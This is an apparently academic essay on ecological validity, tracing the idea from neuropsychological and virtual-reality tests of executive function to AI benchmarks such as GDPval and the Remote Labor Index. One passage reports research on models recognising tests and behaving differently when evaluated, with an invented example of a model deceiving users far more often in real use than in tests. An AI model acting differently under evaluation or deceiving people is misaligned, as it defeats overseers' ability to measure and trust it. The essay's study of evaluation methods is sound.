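Defenders also offer reasons why conventional tests miss certain patients. *Development and validation of a self-report questionnaire to assess executive functions* repeats the objection that the examiner sets the goals in most tests. *Assessment of Executive Function in Everyday Life*, about a Norwegian version of the cooking test for children, argues that standard tests measure narrow processes, while daily activities are open-ended and draw on many abilities at once.

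Some of the evidence against the Six Elements Test fits this explanation. The test correlated only with the home chores, which were the least structured of the three outcomes and depended most on remembering intentions. Its designers meant it to capture these demands, and Chaytor and Schmitter-Edgecombe's review would lead us to expect it to do best where the demands match. But the D-KEFS predicted the same chores better, so a conventional battery can predict unstructured behavior too.

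Another argument is that nobody knows exactly what some conventional tests measure. *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control* points out, for example, that the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test was not originally a measure of executive functions. This makes a low score hard to interpret, but the test can still be a good predictor. Part B of the Trail Making Test is just as hard to interpret, yet it was the best predictor among people with mild cognitive impairment.

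There is little direct evidence that realism itself improves tests. *Executive functions in adults*, a 2026 review of computerized test batteries, reports only "modest evidence" that lifelike items improve other kinds of validity and reliability, but warns that abstract tasks may miss problems that appear outside the laboratory.

The researchers who tested the 93 volunteers said they didn't know which test would have predicted better in a more impaired group. Defenders need a study in which patients with frontal damage take both kinds of test and are then observed at home. It would need many patients, and it could not rely on questionnaires, because many of the patients may be poor judges of their own difficulties. It would also have to record what help each patient had at home, since a patient like R.P. could look capable or incapable depending on whether she was carrying her pager.

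## Virtual environments as a compromise between control and realism (1990s to 2026)

An examiner giving the Multiple Errands Test has to take the patient to a shopping street, get permission from the shops and accept whatever happens there. One patient may find the shops empty, and the next may have to stand in line. In 2011 Logie, Trawley and Law listed these drawbacks and added that the test takes a long time and is hard to adapt for other clinics.

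A virtual environment is a computer-generated scene that people can act in, shown either on an ordinary screen or in a headset that surrounds the wearer (immersive virtual reality). In a simulated street, every patient finds the same shops, and the computer can log each response, error and delay. Albert Rizzo, Thomas Parsons and others therefore hoped to combine the control of a laboratory with the realism of daily life. Parsons, Carlew and colleagues (2015), in *The potential of function-led virtual environments for ecologically valid measures*, add that the software shouldn't replace the neuropsychologist, whose observations of the patient are valuable.

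The software has given researchers control, and people tend to find the scenes lifelike. But few researchers have compared scores on virtual tests with how people manage at home, so there is little evidence that these tests predict daily life better than older ones.

### Old tests in virtual rooms

Many designers began by moving an existing test into a virtual scene. In the 1990s, Pugnetti and colleagues adapted a card-sorting test to a virtual building. Participants went from room to room, choosing doors by their shape, color or number of portholes, and the rule changed periodically, as in the card test. Healthy people did better than neurological patients on both versions, but scores on the two correlated only weakly. Parsons and colleagues suspect that the virtual version also tested people's ability to find their way around the building.

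In 2001 Elkind and colleagues removed the navigation by setting the test on a beach, where people delivered frisbees, sodas, popsicles and beach balls to matching umbrellas. Healthy people's scores agreed with card sorting on every scale except perseverative errors, which people make when they keep following an old rule. Clinicians look for these errors after frontal damage.

In the virtual classroom, a child does a standard attention test while a bell rings, the teacher answers the door or the principal walks in. These interruptions have sometimes helped researchers identify children with attention problems. A version called AULA also tracks head movements, so an examiner can compare how much a child looks away with and without a distraction, as *Marrying Past and Present Neuropsychology* illustrates. Other designers have put the Stroop test on a television in a virtual living room. *Development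 and validation of virtual reality-based Rey Auditory Verbal Learning Test* (Gottlieb, Doniger and colleagues, 2022) describes a word-list memory test built around a conversation with a secretary in a virtual office.

Moving a test into a virtual environment can change people's scores. *Immersive Virtual Reality–Based Methods for Assessing Executive Functioning* (Kirkham, Kooijman and colleagues, 2024) describes two comparisons with the paper Stroop test. In a virtual classroom, people did worse at naming colors and reading words but better at the interference part, which is the main purpose of the test. In a virtual apartment, they were less accurate than on paper. Clinicians therefore can't use the paper test's norms, which are the scores of healthy people, to judge whether a patient's virtual score is unusual.

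Parsons and colleagues consider such tests little more than old laboratory tasks with new scenery. Someone who doubts that card sorting reveals much about daily life has no reason to think that sorting doors reveals more.

### Starting from the activity

Burgess and colleagues had proposed an alternative in 2006, the function-led approach. The researcher starts with an observable everyday behavior, works backward through the actions that lead to it, and asks how that sequence could break down. For shopping, the sequence might include choosing an order for the errands, remembering the list, and returning to an errand after an interruption. A test built this way can show which step a patient gets wrong.

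The Multitasking in the City Test, which Jovanovski and colleagues published in 2012, follows this approach. Patients run errands in a virtual city with a post office, a bank, a pet store and other buildings. They can enter any building but can only do things in the ones the errands require. Jovanovski and colleagues imposed fewer rules than the original errands test did, to see aimless behavior as well as rule-breaking. Compared with an earlier healthy sample, 13 patients with strokes or head injuries planned their errands adequately but made more errors in carrying them out. This resembles the pattern in the London patients, and a paper test of planning might have missed it.

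The city test also shows how hard it can be for a virtual test to fail. In the patient study, scores correlated with standard tests, which Parsons and colleagues report as a sign of validity. In a second study, with 30 people, scores had little relation to other tests of executive function except the Six Elements Test. They report that result too as consistent with the test being valid, and more ecologically valid than traditional tests. Either reading is defensible, but a researcher who would accept both results as support hasn't tested whether the new test is valid. To do that, she has to decide beforehand which older tests it should agree with, and how closely.

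Several groups have made virtual versions of the Multiple Errands Test. McGeorge and colleagues replaced the shopping with work-related errands, which five patients with brain injuries and five healthy people did in real and virtual versions of a building. Performance was similar in both, but a sample of ten is too small to show how closely the two versions agree. The early virtual tests had crude graphics, and researchers had to film the sessions and score them by hand. Later ones are set in simulated shops, and their scores have distinguished healthy people from patients with strokes or obsessive-compulsive disorder.

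### The Virtual Reality Everyday Assessment Lab

The Virtual Reality Everyday Assessment Lab (VR-EAL) is a battery of cognitive tests taken in a headset. A session lasts about 70 minutes and alternates between tutorials and a continuous story in which the participant carries out everyday tasks. The tasks test memory for things to do later, recognition of things seen earlier, planning, multitasking, and attention to sights and sounds.

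Kourtesis, Collina and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of the Virtual Reality Everyday Assessment Lab (VR-EAL)*, gave the VR-EAL and a long set of paper tests to 41 people, 18 of whom regularly played video games. Scores on the virtual tasks correlated with those on the equivalent paper tests. The virtual battery took less time, and participants found it more pleasant and more like real life.

Kourtesis and colleagues called this last result ecological validity, but it is a rating of resemblance, which *Assessment of goal-directed behavior with the 3D videogame EPELI* more accurately calls "ecological face validity". The study included no patients and didn't measure how participants functioned at home. According to *An ecologically valid examination of event-based and time-based prospective memory* (2021), the paper tests used for comparison included the Rivermead memory test and the BADS,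 which are lifelike themselves. So the correlations show that one lifelike test agrees with others, and the evidence that those others predict daily functioning is mixed.

The battery can still be useful for research that doesn't need a forecast. In the 2021 study, researchers used it to study which abilities people rely on to remember an intention. *Beyond the Testing Room*, a 2026 article in favor of virtual memory tests, reports that in that study, remembering to act when something happens depended on recognition memory and visual attention, whereas remembering to act at a certain time depended more on planning.

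### Four kinds of evidence

Designers of virtual tests use four kinds of comparison to support them, and often treat one as if it were another.

| What the researcher compares | An example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and healthy people | After a stroke, nine people were slower and made more errors on virtual errands than 30 healthy people | Which of the patients will struggle at home |
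| The virtual test and older tests | VR-EAL and paper tests, 41 people | Whether either predicts daily life |
| The virtual task and the same task in a real place | A virtual and a real library, 60 people | Whether people act the same way when nobody is testing them |
| The virtual test and a record of daily functioning | The city test and ratings by people close to the patient, 13 patients | Whether an older test would have predicted as well |

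Researchers also give these comparisons confusing names. In the game EPELI, players have to remember and do a list of chores in a virtual apartment. In one study, 38 children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) did more irrelevant things in the game than 38 other children. The paper on the game's adult version calls this predictive validity, although the researchers already knew which children had the diagnosis. *Ecological Validity of Virtual Reality Daily Living Activities Screening for Early Dementia* defines veridicality as a relation to scores on other tests that predict real-world performance, so a test could be veridical without anyone comparing it with daily life. *Impact of Virtual Reality Cognitive and Motor Exercises on Brain Health* concludes from VR-EAL's agreement with lifelike paper tests that it can predict how people function in real life.

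That inference doesn't follow. Suppose an older test correlates at .5 with daily functioning and a virtual test correlates at .43 with the older test. The possible correlations between the virtual test and daily functioning lie between

r₁·r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

which here runs from −.57 to almost 1. The extremes are unlikely, but the agreement between the tests rules out very little. With an older test at .5, the two tests would have to correlate above .87 before the virtual one was certain to have any positive relation to daily life.

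If the virtual test is related to daily functioning only through what it shares with the older test, its correlation with daily functioning is .5 × .43, or about .22, much lower than the older test's. The correlation between the two tests can't show whether the virtual one also measures something useful that the older one misses. Kirkham and colleagues add that two tests may agree because they share the same faults. *Beyond the Testing Room* (2026) calls it a paradox to check virtual tests against the tests their designers criticize, but defends this as a first step.

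Analyzing patients and healthy people together can make a virtual test seem better at predicting daily functioning than it is. Suppose patients score two standard deviations below healthy people on both the test and a measure of daily functioning. A researcher who pools equal numbers from each group will find a correlation of .5 even if test scores and functioning are uncorrelated within each group. A clinician who wants to know which patients function better than others needs the correlation among patients alone.

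Two studies made the comparison with a real place more convincing. Renison and colleagues had 30 people with traumatic brain injuries and 30 healthy people do a library task in both a virtual and a real library, and the scores were strongly correlated. In *Comparison of Occupational Performance in Immersive Virtual and Real Environments*, stroke patients in Shenzhen went shopping in both a real and a virtual setting, and a coin toss decided which came first so that practice wouldn't consistently favor one setting. This design tests whether a simulation can replace a trip outside, which matters for clinics with no shopping street nearby.

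### What correlates with daily functioning

Performance on some virtual tests is related to daily functioning. *Functional Living Skills* reports that people with dementia who made more errors in virtual medicine and suitcase tasks had lower scores for independence in daily activities, with correlations of −.49 and −.44. These figures are close to those for conventional tests. Josman and colleagues found that performance in a virtual supermarket predicted how well 24 people with strokes managed everyday activities.

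The correlation between the city test and relatives' ratings is harder to interpret because there were only 13 patients. With so few, a correlation is statistically significant only if it exceeds about .55, so a replication with more patients would probably find a weaker one.

Kirkham and colleagues searched for studies that used a headset to assess executive functions in adults, and found 19. Only Miskowiak and colleagues, who used a cooking task in a virtual kitchen, checked scores against real-life functioning. At most one of the 19 studies could therefore have shown that a virtual test predicts daily life better than an older test does. Most researchers compared their scenes with conventional tests, and they typically reported only the statistically significant correlations. For a game set in outer space, for example, 10 of 36 correlations with standard tasks were significant. About two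 would be expected by chance, but most of the game's scores still had no clear relation to the standard scores.

Lee, Kim and Park (2024), in *Concurrent Validity of Virtual Reality-Based Assessment of Executive Function*, pooled nine studies and found an average correlation of about .43 between virtual and paper tests, with a margin of error from .28 to .55. They report it as a Fisher's z of 0.454, a transformed correlation that is easier to average. The correlations varied widely between studies, and there were signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Four of the nine studies included both patients and healthy people, which can inflate a correlation, as described above.

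Lee and colleagues conclude that virtual tests are a valid alternative to traditional ones. Their statistics support a weaker claim, because two tests that correlate at .43 share only 18% of their variance, and many people who do badly on one will do fairly well on the other. The average correlation also doesn't show which test is the better guide to daily life. Virtual tests adapted from paper tests and those set in everyday scenes showed no detectable difference, but nine studies are too few to rule one out.

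Later reviews have found similar gaps. *Exploring Cognitive Functions Through Virtual Reality* (Carral-Trucios, Martinez-Zaldivar and Saura-Carrasco, 2026) covers 21 headset studies published between 2021 and early 2025.

| Type of evidence | Studies, out of 21 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other tests | 14 | Correlations from .29 to .66 |
| Prediction, mostly of psychiatric problems | 5 | Correlations from .38 to .43, and one classifier that separated groups very well |
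| Stability when people repeat the test | 2 | Correlations from .18 to .85 |

Most of the five studies of prediction relied on a questionnaire from one parent and didn't observe behavior or follow the children over time. The lowest figure for stability is a serious problem, because a test with a reliability of .18 can't be expected to correlate above about .35 with an outcome measure whose reliability is .7, however lifelike its scenes are.

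Reviewers' labels can also make the evidence look better or worse than it is. *Naturalistic assessments across the lifespan* covers 30 studies of lifelike tests of the ability to hold back a response. Of the 14 that checked agreement with standard measures, it rates 11 as good, though it describes the correlations in one of those 11 as "negligible to moderate". It rates another study as poor because children did better on average on the television version of a task than on the virtual one. That difference doesn't show disagreement, because the children could have ranked in the same order on both versions.

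These tests are mainly meant for people with brain injuries. *Ecologically valid virtual reality-based technologies for assessment and rehabilitation* attributes the lack of robust evidence for this group to small samples and weak study designs.

### Sickness, games and missing norms

Some people feel dizzy or nauseated in a headset, and this cybersickness can make them perform worse. Kirkham and colleagues cite one study in which reaction times correlated at .5 with nausea, and another in which accuracy on a memory task correlated at −.32 with sickness. An examiner who doesn't ask about symptoms therefore can't tell whether a patient who responds slowly is impaired or just queasy. Researchers measured cybersickness in only four of the 19 studies. Kourtesis and colleagues found that VR-EAL didn't cause it, but their participants were between 18 and 45, and many neurological patients are much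 older.

Experience with video games could also help people in a virtual test. In the VR-EAL study, gamers scored no better than non-gamers. They finished faster, but they also finished the paper tests faster, so the headset may not have been the reason. With groups of 18 and 23 people, however, a significance test would have a good chance of detecting only a large gap, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. A smaller advantage could still matter when a clinician compares a retired patient who has never played video games with a 25-year-old who plays every day.

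Most virtual tests also lack norms. Simply Psychology's *Can Virtual Reality Boost Ecological Validity in Neuropsychological Testing?* summarizes a 2023 review by Pieri, Tosi and Romano, who found 287 eligible studies from 2000 to 2021. Only three tools had both norms and good enough evidence for clinical use, with normative samples of 243 to 1,469 people. All three test attention and memory, and one is AULA, the attention test in a virtual classroom. So clinicians had no virtual test with adequate norms for planning or multitasking, the abilities that first made neuropsychologists distrust conventional tests. Norms may also be hard to maintain, since a new headset or a redrawn scene might shift people's scores, as the move from paper did.

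### Whether control and realism trade off

Better technology made virtual tests both more realistic and better controlled. Later errands tests look more lifelike than the early ones, and the computer scores them automatically, whereas researchers once had to watch films. Yet researchers usually describe virtual tests as a compromise, which suggests that a designer gives up some control for each gain in realism.

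Tighter control leaves the patient less freedom to act. A program that explains each task and moves the story along does some of the organizing that the London patients had to do themselves, so it could miss problems like theirs. Jovanovski and colleagues loosened the rules to avoid this, but a patient who enters the pet store for no reason is harder to score than one who picks the wrong door.

Simulated situations also have no real consequences, which lets researchers study things they otherwise couldn't. In a virtual street, 24 adolescents with ADHD were hit by cars twice as often as 24 others, in an experiment that would be unethical on a real road. But all the participants knew the cars were harmless, which is the kind of knowledge that worried Orne. If this made both groups equally careless, the comparison between them is still informative, but the accident rate isn't.

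Patil and colleagues gave 40 people moral dilemmas both as text and in virtual reality. Many who rejected the utilitarian choice (the one that does the most good overall) when reading made it in virtual reality. The format therefore affected people's choices, but the result doesn't show which format is closer to how they would act in a real emergency, because researchers can't stage one for comparison.

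Designers also choose the scenes. Brunswik wanted researchers to draw situations from a stated population, but a virtual supermarket is a single situation whose designer decides how crowded it is, how long the shopping list is, and whether the shopper has to hurry. Logie and colleagues tested 165 people with their Edinburgh Virtual Errands Test, but Parsons and colleagues list the test's lack of generalizability to other scenarios as a limitation.

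Software makes this problem easier to solve than it was for Brunswik, who needed someone to follow a student around with a measuring tape. A team could record how busy real shops are and what people buy there, generate dozens of virtual shops with the same mix of conditions, and give each patient a random few. The team could then calculate how much a patient's score depends on the particular shop. None of the tests described here works this way.

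Parsons and colleagues suggest another improvement, starting with real-world outcomes. A team would collect records of crashes and traffic violations, build a driving simulator that reproduces the situations in which people with frontal damage make mistakes, and compare drivers' performance in it with their conventional test results and driving records. Driving is a promising place to try this because several studies have found that simulators predict how people drive on real roads.

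## Which meaning AI researchers use (2020 to 2026)

In 2015 researchers published more than 750,000 questions about photographs to test whether computers could answer them, partly to help blind people. But they collected the questions from sighted people online, whom they asked to stump a smart robot. Another team later had blind people photograph their surroundings with their phones and ask about the pictures. These questions were often incomplete and almost always started with "what", and 21% required reading text. Many couldn't be answered because the photograph was poor or missed the object. Models built for the sighted people's questions did poorly on the blind people's questions.

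In *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) urged AI researchers to care about ecological validity. They were writing about programs that people control in ordinary language, such as voice assistants. They defined ecological validity as the degree to which findings generalize to naturally occurring scenarios, and called it a special case of external validity. Elsewhere in the paper, they called a benchmark ecologically valid if it is closely connected to a real use, and research ecologically valid if it aims to build something people would benefit from. They cited Bronfenbrenner, who had denied that a natural setting makes a study valid, but didn't mention Brunswik.

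De Vries and colleagues describe an ideal procedure and five common departures from it. In the ideal procedure, researchers find people who need help with a task, record them doing it with a hidden human operator who plays the part of the program, train a model on the recordings, and have the same kind of people judge the result. The departures are invented language, artificial tasks, the wrong users, scripts, and allowing only one question. In one set of booking conversations, the script told people that the restaurant "should serve chinese food and should be in the south", and one of them asked for a place "in the south that serves chinese", where most people would just say "Chinese restaurant".

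The photograph example is good evidence that it matters whose questions a benchmark contains. But the two sets differed in picture quality as well as in their questions, so the example doesn't show which difference mattered most.

### Definitions in 2025 and 2026

*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) describes ecological validity as designing tasks whose structure and demands resemble those of real applications. This is what neuropsychologists call verisimilitude.

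Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, ask instead whether measurements represent how people use models "in the wild". They held a workshop where 23 journalism professionals discussed how to test AI for newsrooms. Beforehand, participants rated how important it was to test various tasks, and the researchers used these ratings and earlier research to choose six, including summarizing and fact checking. Choosing by importance can catch rare but serious situations, like a pilot's landings, that a random sample would miss. But the researchers invited people who had experience with AI tools for news, so other journalists might have rated the tasks differently.

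Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, ask whether the setting of a test approximates the setting in which people will use the model. They worry that models may behave differently during tests, as Orne worried about human volunteers. They cite research by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in a widely used coding benchmark but in under 1% of real conversations. Vishwarupe and colleagues claim only that the context of a test can change what a model does, not that models are aware in any deep sense.

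They propose measuring this as the difference between how often a behavior occurs in test-like contexts and how often it occurs in contexts like real use. In their invented example, a model deceives people in 5% of tests, below a limit of 10%. If the model deceives people 20 percentage points more often in real use, the true rate is 25%. Running more of the same tests wouldn't reveal this, because they would also measure the 5%. To calculate the difference, evaluators first have to describe the contexts of real use, which is Brunswik's problem of defining the population. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that no such description is possible for tasks that exist only as tests.

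Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) define ecological validity in the main text of *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* as resemblance to real use. In an appendix, they define it as whether conclusions generalize, and describe realism as test data indistinguishable from data collected in deployment. They had language models write test prompts for a chatbot that social workers in American schools use to prepare questions for meetings with teachers. They measured how close these prompts were to examples from the social workers in content and style. The content score is about 1 if the new prompts are as close to the examples as the examples are to each other, and 0 if they are no closer than random noise.

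Holleman and colleagues had objected that nobody can measure naturalness in general. Truong and colleagues avoid the objection by comparing their prompts with one group's prompts. Their style score is harder to read. It is

1 / (1 + d)

where d is the average distance between the new prompts and the examples. On the scale they use, d can't exceed 2, so even the least realistic style possible would score .33, and a completely unrelated one .5.

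How informative a high score is depends on the examples used in the test. In an earlier study, social workers designed 16 prompts in a workshop, but people may write differently there than at the end of a tiring day. Six social workers who reviewed samples found the new prompts more realistic than those from a simpler method, but this was a small group's judgment of resemblance.

*The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) is about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. It points out that a benchmark's tasks, simulated users, tools, permissions and standards of success may all differ from those of the product a company wants to evaluate, so evaluators have to establish ecological validity rather than assume it. In neuropsychology, by contrast, Burgess and colleagues called tests modeled on real activities "inherently ecologically valid" in 1998.

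### A citation to Brunswik

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines ecological validity as how closely a benchmark's tasks resemble real workflows, and cites Brunswik's 1956 book on representative design. Brunswik used neither term to mean resemblance, so the citation repeats the confusion that Hammond complained about in psychology.

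Bisht and colleagues also cite *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, in which Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues review about 110 publications that criticize benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues mention ecological validity when they summarize an earlier survey that called for evaluations centered on applications, but they don't define it there. Some AI researchers do know the neuropsychologists' work, however. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) cites Chaytor and Schmitter-Edgecombe's 2003 review of how well tests predict everyday skills.

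The wrong citation doesn't weaken Bisht and colleagues' argument. Scientists spend weeks or months on questions that depend on earlier answers, while many benchmarks reward a single correct prediction. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents, in which the agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. A benchmark of single questions would miss such failures, much as the standard clinical tests missed the problems patients had on the London street. This is a good reason to think such benchmarks leave out an important demand of scientific work, but it doesn't show whether their scores predict which systems help scientists.

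### How designers choose benchmark tasks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading AI conferences up to 2024. Twenty-nine specialists answered a set of questions about each paper, including whether the task was ecologically valid, explained on the form as "would a person really use a model in this way?"

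| Type of task | Example | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete real task | Writing a database query to answer a request | Under 10% |
| Partly real task | Real people's shopping requests on a mock website | 32.3% |
| Representative task | Exam-style science questions | 36.9% |
| Constructed task | Questions about an invented conversation | 40.7% |

A benchmark can appear in more than one row. "Representative" doesn't have Brunswik's meaning here, since exam questions aren't a sample of what people ask a model.

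The reviewers recorded sampling separately. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items, and 7% used only random sampling. Even these benchmarks may not have sampled real use. One, for example, took informal passages from a database of academic papers and tested whether models could rewrite them in academic prose. The passages may be a fair sample of the database, but the database doesn't record what people ask chatbots to rewrite. More than half the benchmarks used at least some targeted sampling, where designers define a set of possible tasks and choose strategically from it. This could resemble Hammond's idea of imitating pollsters, but only if the designers know the mix of tasks in real use and match it.

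Other benchmarks used whatever material was available. Bean and colleagues report in one passage that 27% of benchmarks did this, but the figures in another add up to 39%. They illustrate the risk with a mathematics exam that doesn't allow calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. The hand-picked general-knowledge questions in the overconfidence research had a similar flaw.

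The review reports that 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, but the detailed counts in the appendix suggest that this figure combines two groups. Only 23 papers, about 5% of the total, made such a comparison. For another 119, the reviewers chose the answer "The benchmark is itself realistic". The review therefore seems to have counted realistic benchmarks as if someone had already checked them against real life, which is the same reasoning behind the phrase "inherently ecologically valid".

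These shares are rough. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, and it stops in 2024, before many of the newer tests of realistic work.

### The older ideas applied to benchmarks

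The social workers' chatbot shows what each of the older ideas would require of a benchmark.

| Idea | Question | Evidence for the social workers' chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Representative design | Where did the tasks come from? | A random sample of the prompts that workers sent over a school year |
| Verisimilitude | Do the tasks demand what the work demands? | A list of what makes a question useful to a teacher, and which of those demands the test includes |
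| Veridicality | Do the scores predict outcomes? | Scores for several models, compared with how much each model helped in meetings |
| Ecological validity in Brunswik's sense | How well does a score signal usefulness? | The correlation between score and usefulness, for a stated set of models or tasks |

Most of the definitions in these papers fall in the second row, but the papers often aim for conclusions that need evidence from the third.

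The last two rows overlap because a benchmark score is a cue to something a buyer can't see directly. Brunswik's version is useful because it separates how good the cue is from how much people rely on it. A company might choose its chatbot entirely by benchmark scores (high utilization) even if the scores poorly predict which chatbot would help its staff (low validity).

It also requires researchers to specify the cases across which they calculate the correlation. A company choosing between models needs the correlation across models, while a doctor deciding which questions to leave to one model needs the correlation across tasks. One can't replace the other, because the models with the highest scores may be the most useful overall even if their scores on particular tasks poorly predict where they help. The study of chatbots and symptoms covered ten scenarios but only three models, so it provides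 much more evidence about the correlation across tasks than across models.

Correlations across models are hard to estimate. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about .63 to be statistically significant, and models from the same company are hardly independent cases. The correlation also shrinks when the models are similar. Suppose scores correlate at .8 with usefulness across all the models of the past few years. Among a group of leading models whose scores vary only a third as much, the expected correlation is about .4, by the standard formula

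r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

where u is the spread of scores in the smaller group divided by the spread in the larger one. Buyers usually choose among leading models, where the score is least informative.

### Where the comparison with patients fails

A neuropsychologist wants to know how one person will manage in one home, whereas millions of people use a language model for purposes as different as programming and medical advice. A coding benchmark may be a good cue to a model's usefulness for programmers but worthless for journalists. An average over all users would depend on how much weight each group gets. Brunswik's view that a cue has a separate validity in each environment applies even more to language models than to patients.

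AI models are also replaced quickly. The chatbot study appeared in 2026 and tested models from 2024. Clinicians can use a test validated years ago because this year's stroke patients are much like those in the original study. New models are designed to differ from old ones, so evaluators can't assume that a correlation measured on one generation will hold for the next.

Developers also have a reason to raise the score itself, since they use it to sell their models. Bean and colleagues warn that once many researchers use a benchmark, they adopt the techniques that suit it, and test questions are likely to leak into the training data even if everyone acts in good faith. The score then becomes a less reliable cue to ability, as grey hair becomes a less reliable cue to age when people dye it. This is less of a problem for memory tests, because patients seldom practice for them.

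Tests designed for people cause a further problem. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that evaluators have to ask whether such a test is still valid for an AI system, as well as whether the results carry over to other situations. A medical licensing exam is a reasonable check on a doctor partly because a person who passes can almost certainly also hold a conversation and notice that a patient looks ill. With a model, each of those abilities has to be checked separately. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* warns that a task may be ecologically valid for a person but not for an AI system. The reverse can also be true, since answering thousands of unconnected requests a minute is normal for a chatbot but would be a bizarre task for a person.

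In some ways models are easier to study than patients. A model that keeps no memory between runs can take the same test a hundred times without practice affecting its results, so evaluators can average out much of the random error. They can also give it thousands of sampled situations, whereas Brunswik found 174 almost too much work. But evaluators often lack a record to sample from. De Vries and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that companies had logs of what people asked their voice assistants, but rarely released them because of customers' privacy and the logs' commercial value.

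## AI tests that resemble real work or sample real use (2024 to 2026)

GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, consists of tasks that professionals wrote from their own jobs. One resembles the work of an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer answering a clinic's request for a quote. The manager uses a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the World Health Organization standards that the equipment has to meet, and sends back an Excel file. The model has to produce that file. Other benchmark designers have bought finished projects from freelancers or taken prompts from records of people's conversations with chatbots.

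All of these tests have some verisimilitude, because their demands resemble those of people's work. But they sample different populations of situations, so each one raises Brunswik's questions about which situations the score is supposed to cover, how the designers drew their sample, what they filtered out, and how many independent situations were left.

### Tasks written by professionals

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and looked in each for the five occupations with the highest total earnings among those done mostly on a computer. They had a language model label each occupation's tasks, as listed in the US Department of Labor's O*NET database, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight for important and frequent ones. They ended up with 44 occupations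 that together earn about $3 trillion a year.

They then recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each wrote requests based on their work, supplied any files the job needed, and produced the finished product. On average, five people reviewed each task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI published five per occupation. To score a model, other professionals from the same occupation compare its work with the human's without being told which is which. This blinding is imperfect because some models have recognizable habits, and Grok's output occasionally included its own name.

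*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports a top score of 74% as of February 2026, achieved by GPT-5.2 Pro, whose work beat the professional's in 60% of comparisons and tied in 14%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, has since tested newer models on its own version, which ranks models only against each other, so it doesn't show how they compare with people.

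The choice of occupations follows a stated rule, so anyone can dispute it, as Brunswik wanted. The choice of tasks within an occupation is looser, because the professionals decided what to write. Patwardhan and colleagues had them match their tasks to O*NET's lists to get broad coverage, and reviewers rated the tasks 4.43 out of 5 on average for representativeness. But broad coverage doesn't ensure that common work appears more often than rare work, and every occupation gets 30 tasks regardless of how many people work in it.

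Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who built a rival benchmark, *Remote Labor Index*, think O*NET is a poor guide even to a benchmark's coverage. Its most detailed list of work activities includes "Read materials to determine needed actions", which almost any office task involves, so a benchmark can cover many such activities with tasks that aren't very varied.

The professionals also had to leave out work that depends on talking to colleagues, on a company's own software, on personal data or on unwritten knowledge, so the remaining requests were self-contained. To test how much this mattered, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, removing hints such as where in the files to find a number or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Newer models may cope better, but the experiment shows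 that the full prompts had spared the model this work, much as the examiner's instructions helped the London patients in the clinic.

Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the tasks in *APEX-Agents* (2026). A model has to find what it needs among files that include duplicates and unrelated, half-finished projects. Brand and Burnham say they can't tell how realistic this deliberate mess is. The designers also used language models to make the tasks harder, so the tasks may be less like ordinary work.

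### Finished projects bought from freelancers

For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues bought work that freelancers had already done instead of asking people to write tasks. An earlier benchmark, SWE-Lancer, had used freelance software jobs, but the index covers a much broader range of work, including animations advertising a pair of earbuds and the redesign of a bathroom from a floor plan and photographs. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, built the index. Scale AI says it chose freelance work because such projects give the clearest view of what AI agents can do on their own.

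The researchers hired 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and collected 550 projects. After filtering and cleaning, they had 240, including a few dozen found elsewhere. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work.

Their population was Upwork's list of 64 categories of work, minus the categories that broke certain rules:

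| Rule | Examples of work it removed |
|---|---|
| One person can do it without talking to the client | Tutoring, project management, customer service |
| Someone can judge it immediately | Search engine optimization, which takes time to show results |
| It can be viewed in a web browser | Desktop applications |
| It doesn't raise concerns about personal data | Most legal work |
| AI can't already do many of the projects | Articles, business writing, advertising copy |

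The last rule, which leaves out writing because models are good at it, lowers the score. It resembles picking tricky quiz questions, as in the overconfidence research, though Mazeika and colleagues applied it only to whole categories and didn't drop individual projects that a model could do. Some of the other rules probably raise the score by excluding client conversations and teamwork, which are likely to be hard for AI. These effects may not cancel out, so a score of 15% doesn't mean AI can do 15% of the work on Upwork.

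The projects covered 23 of the 64 categories. Within those categories, the freelancers chose which old projects to sell, for an average of $41. They may have picked ones they were proud of or still had the files for.

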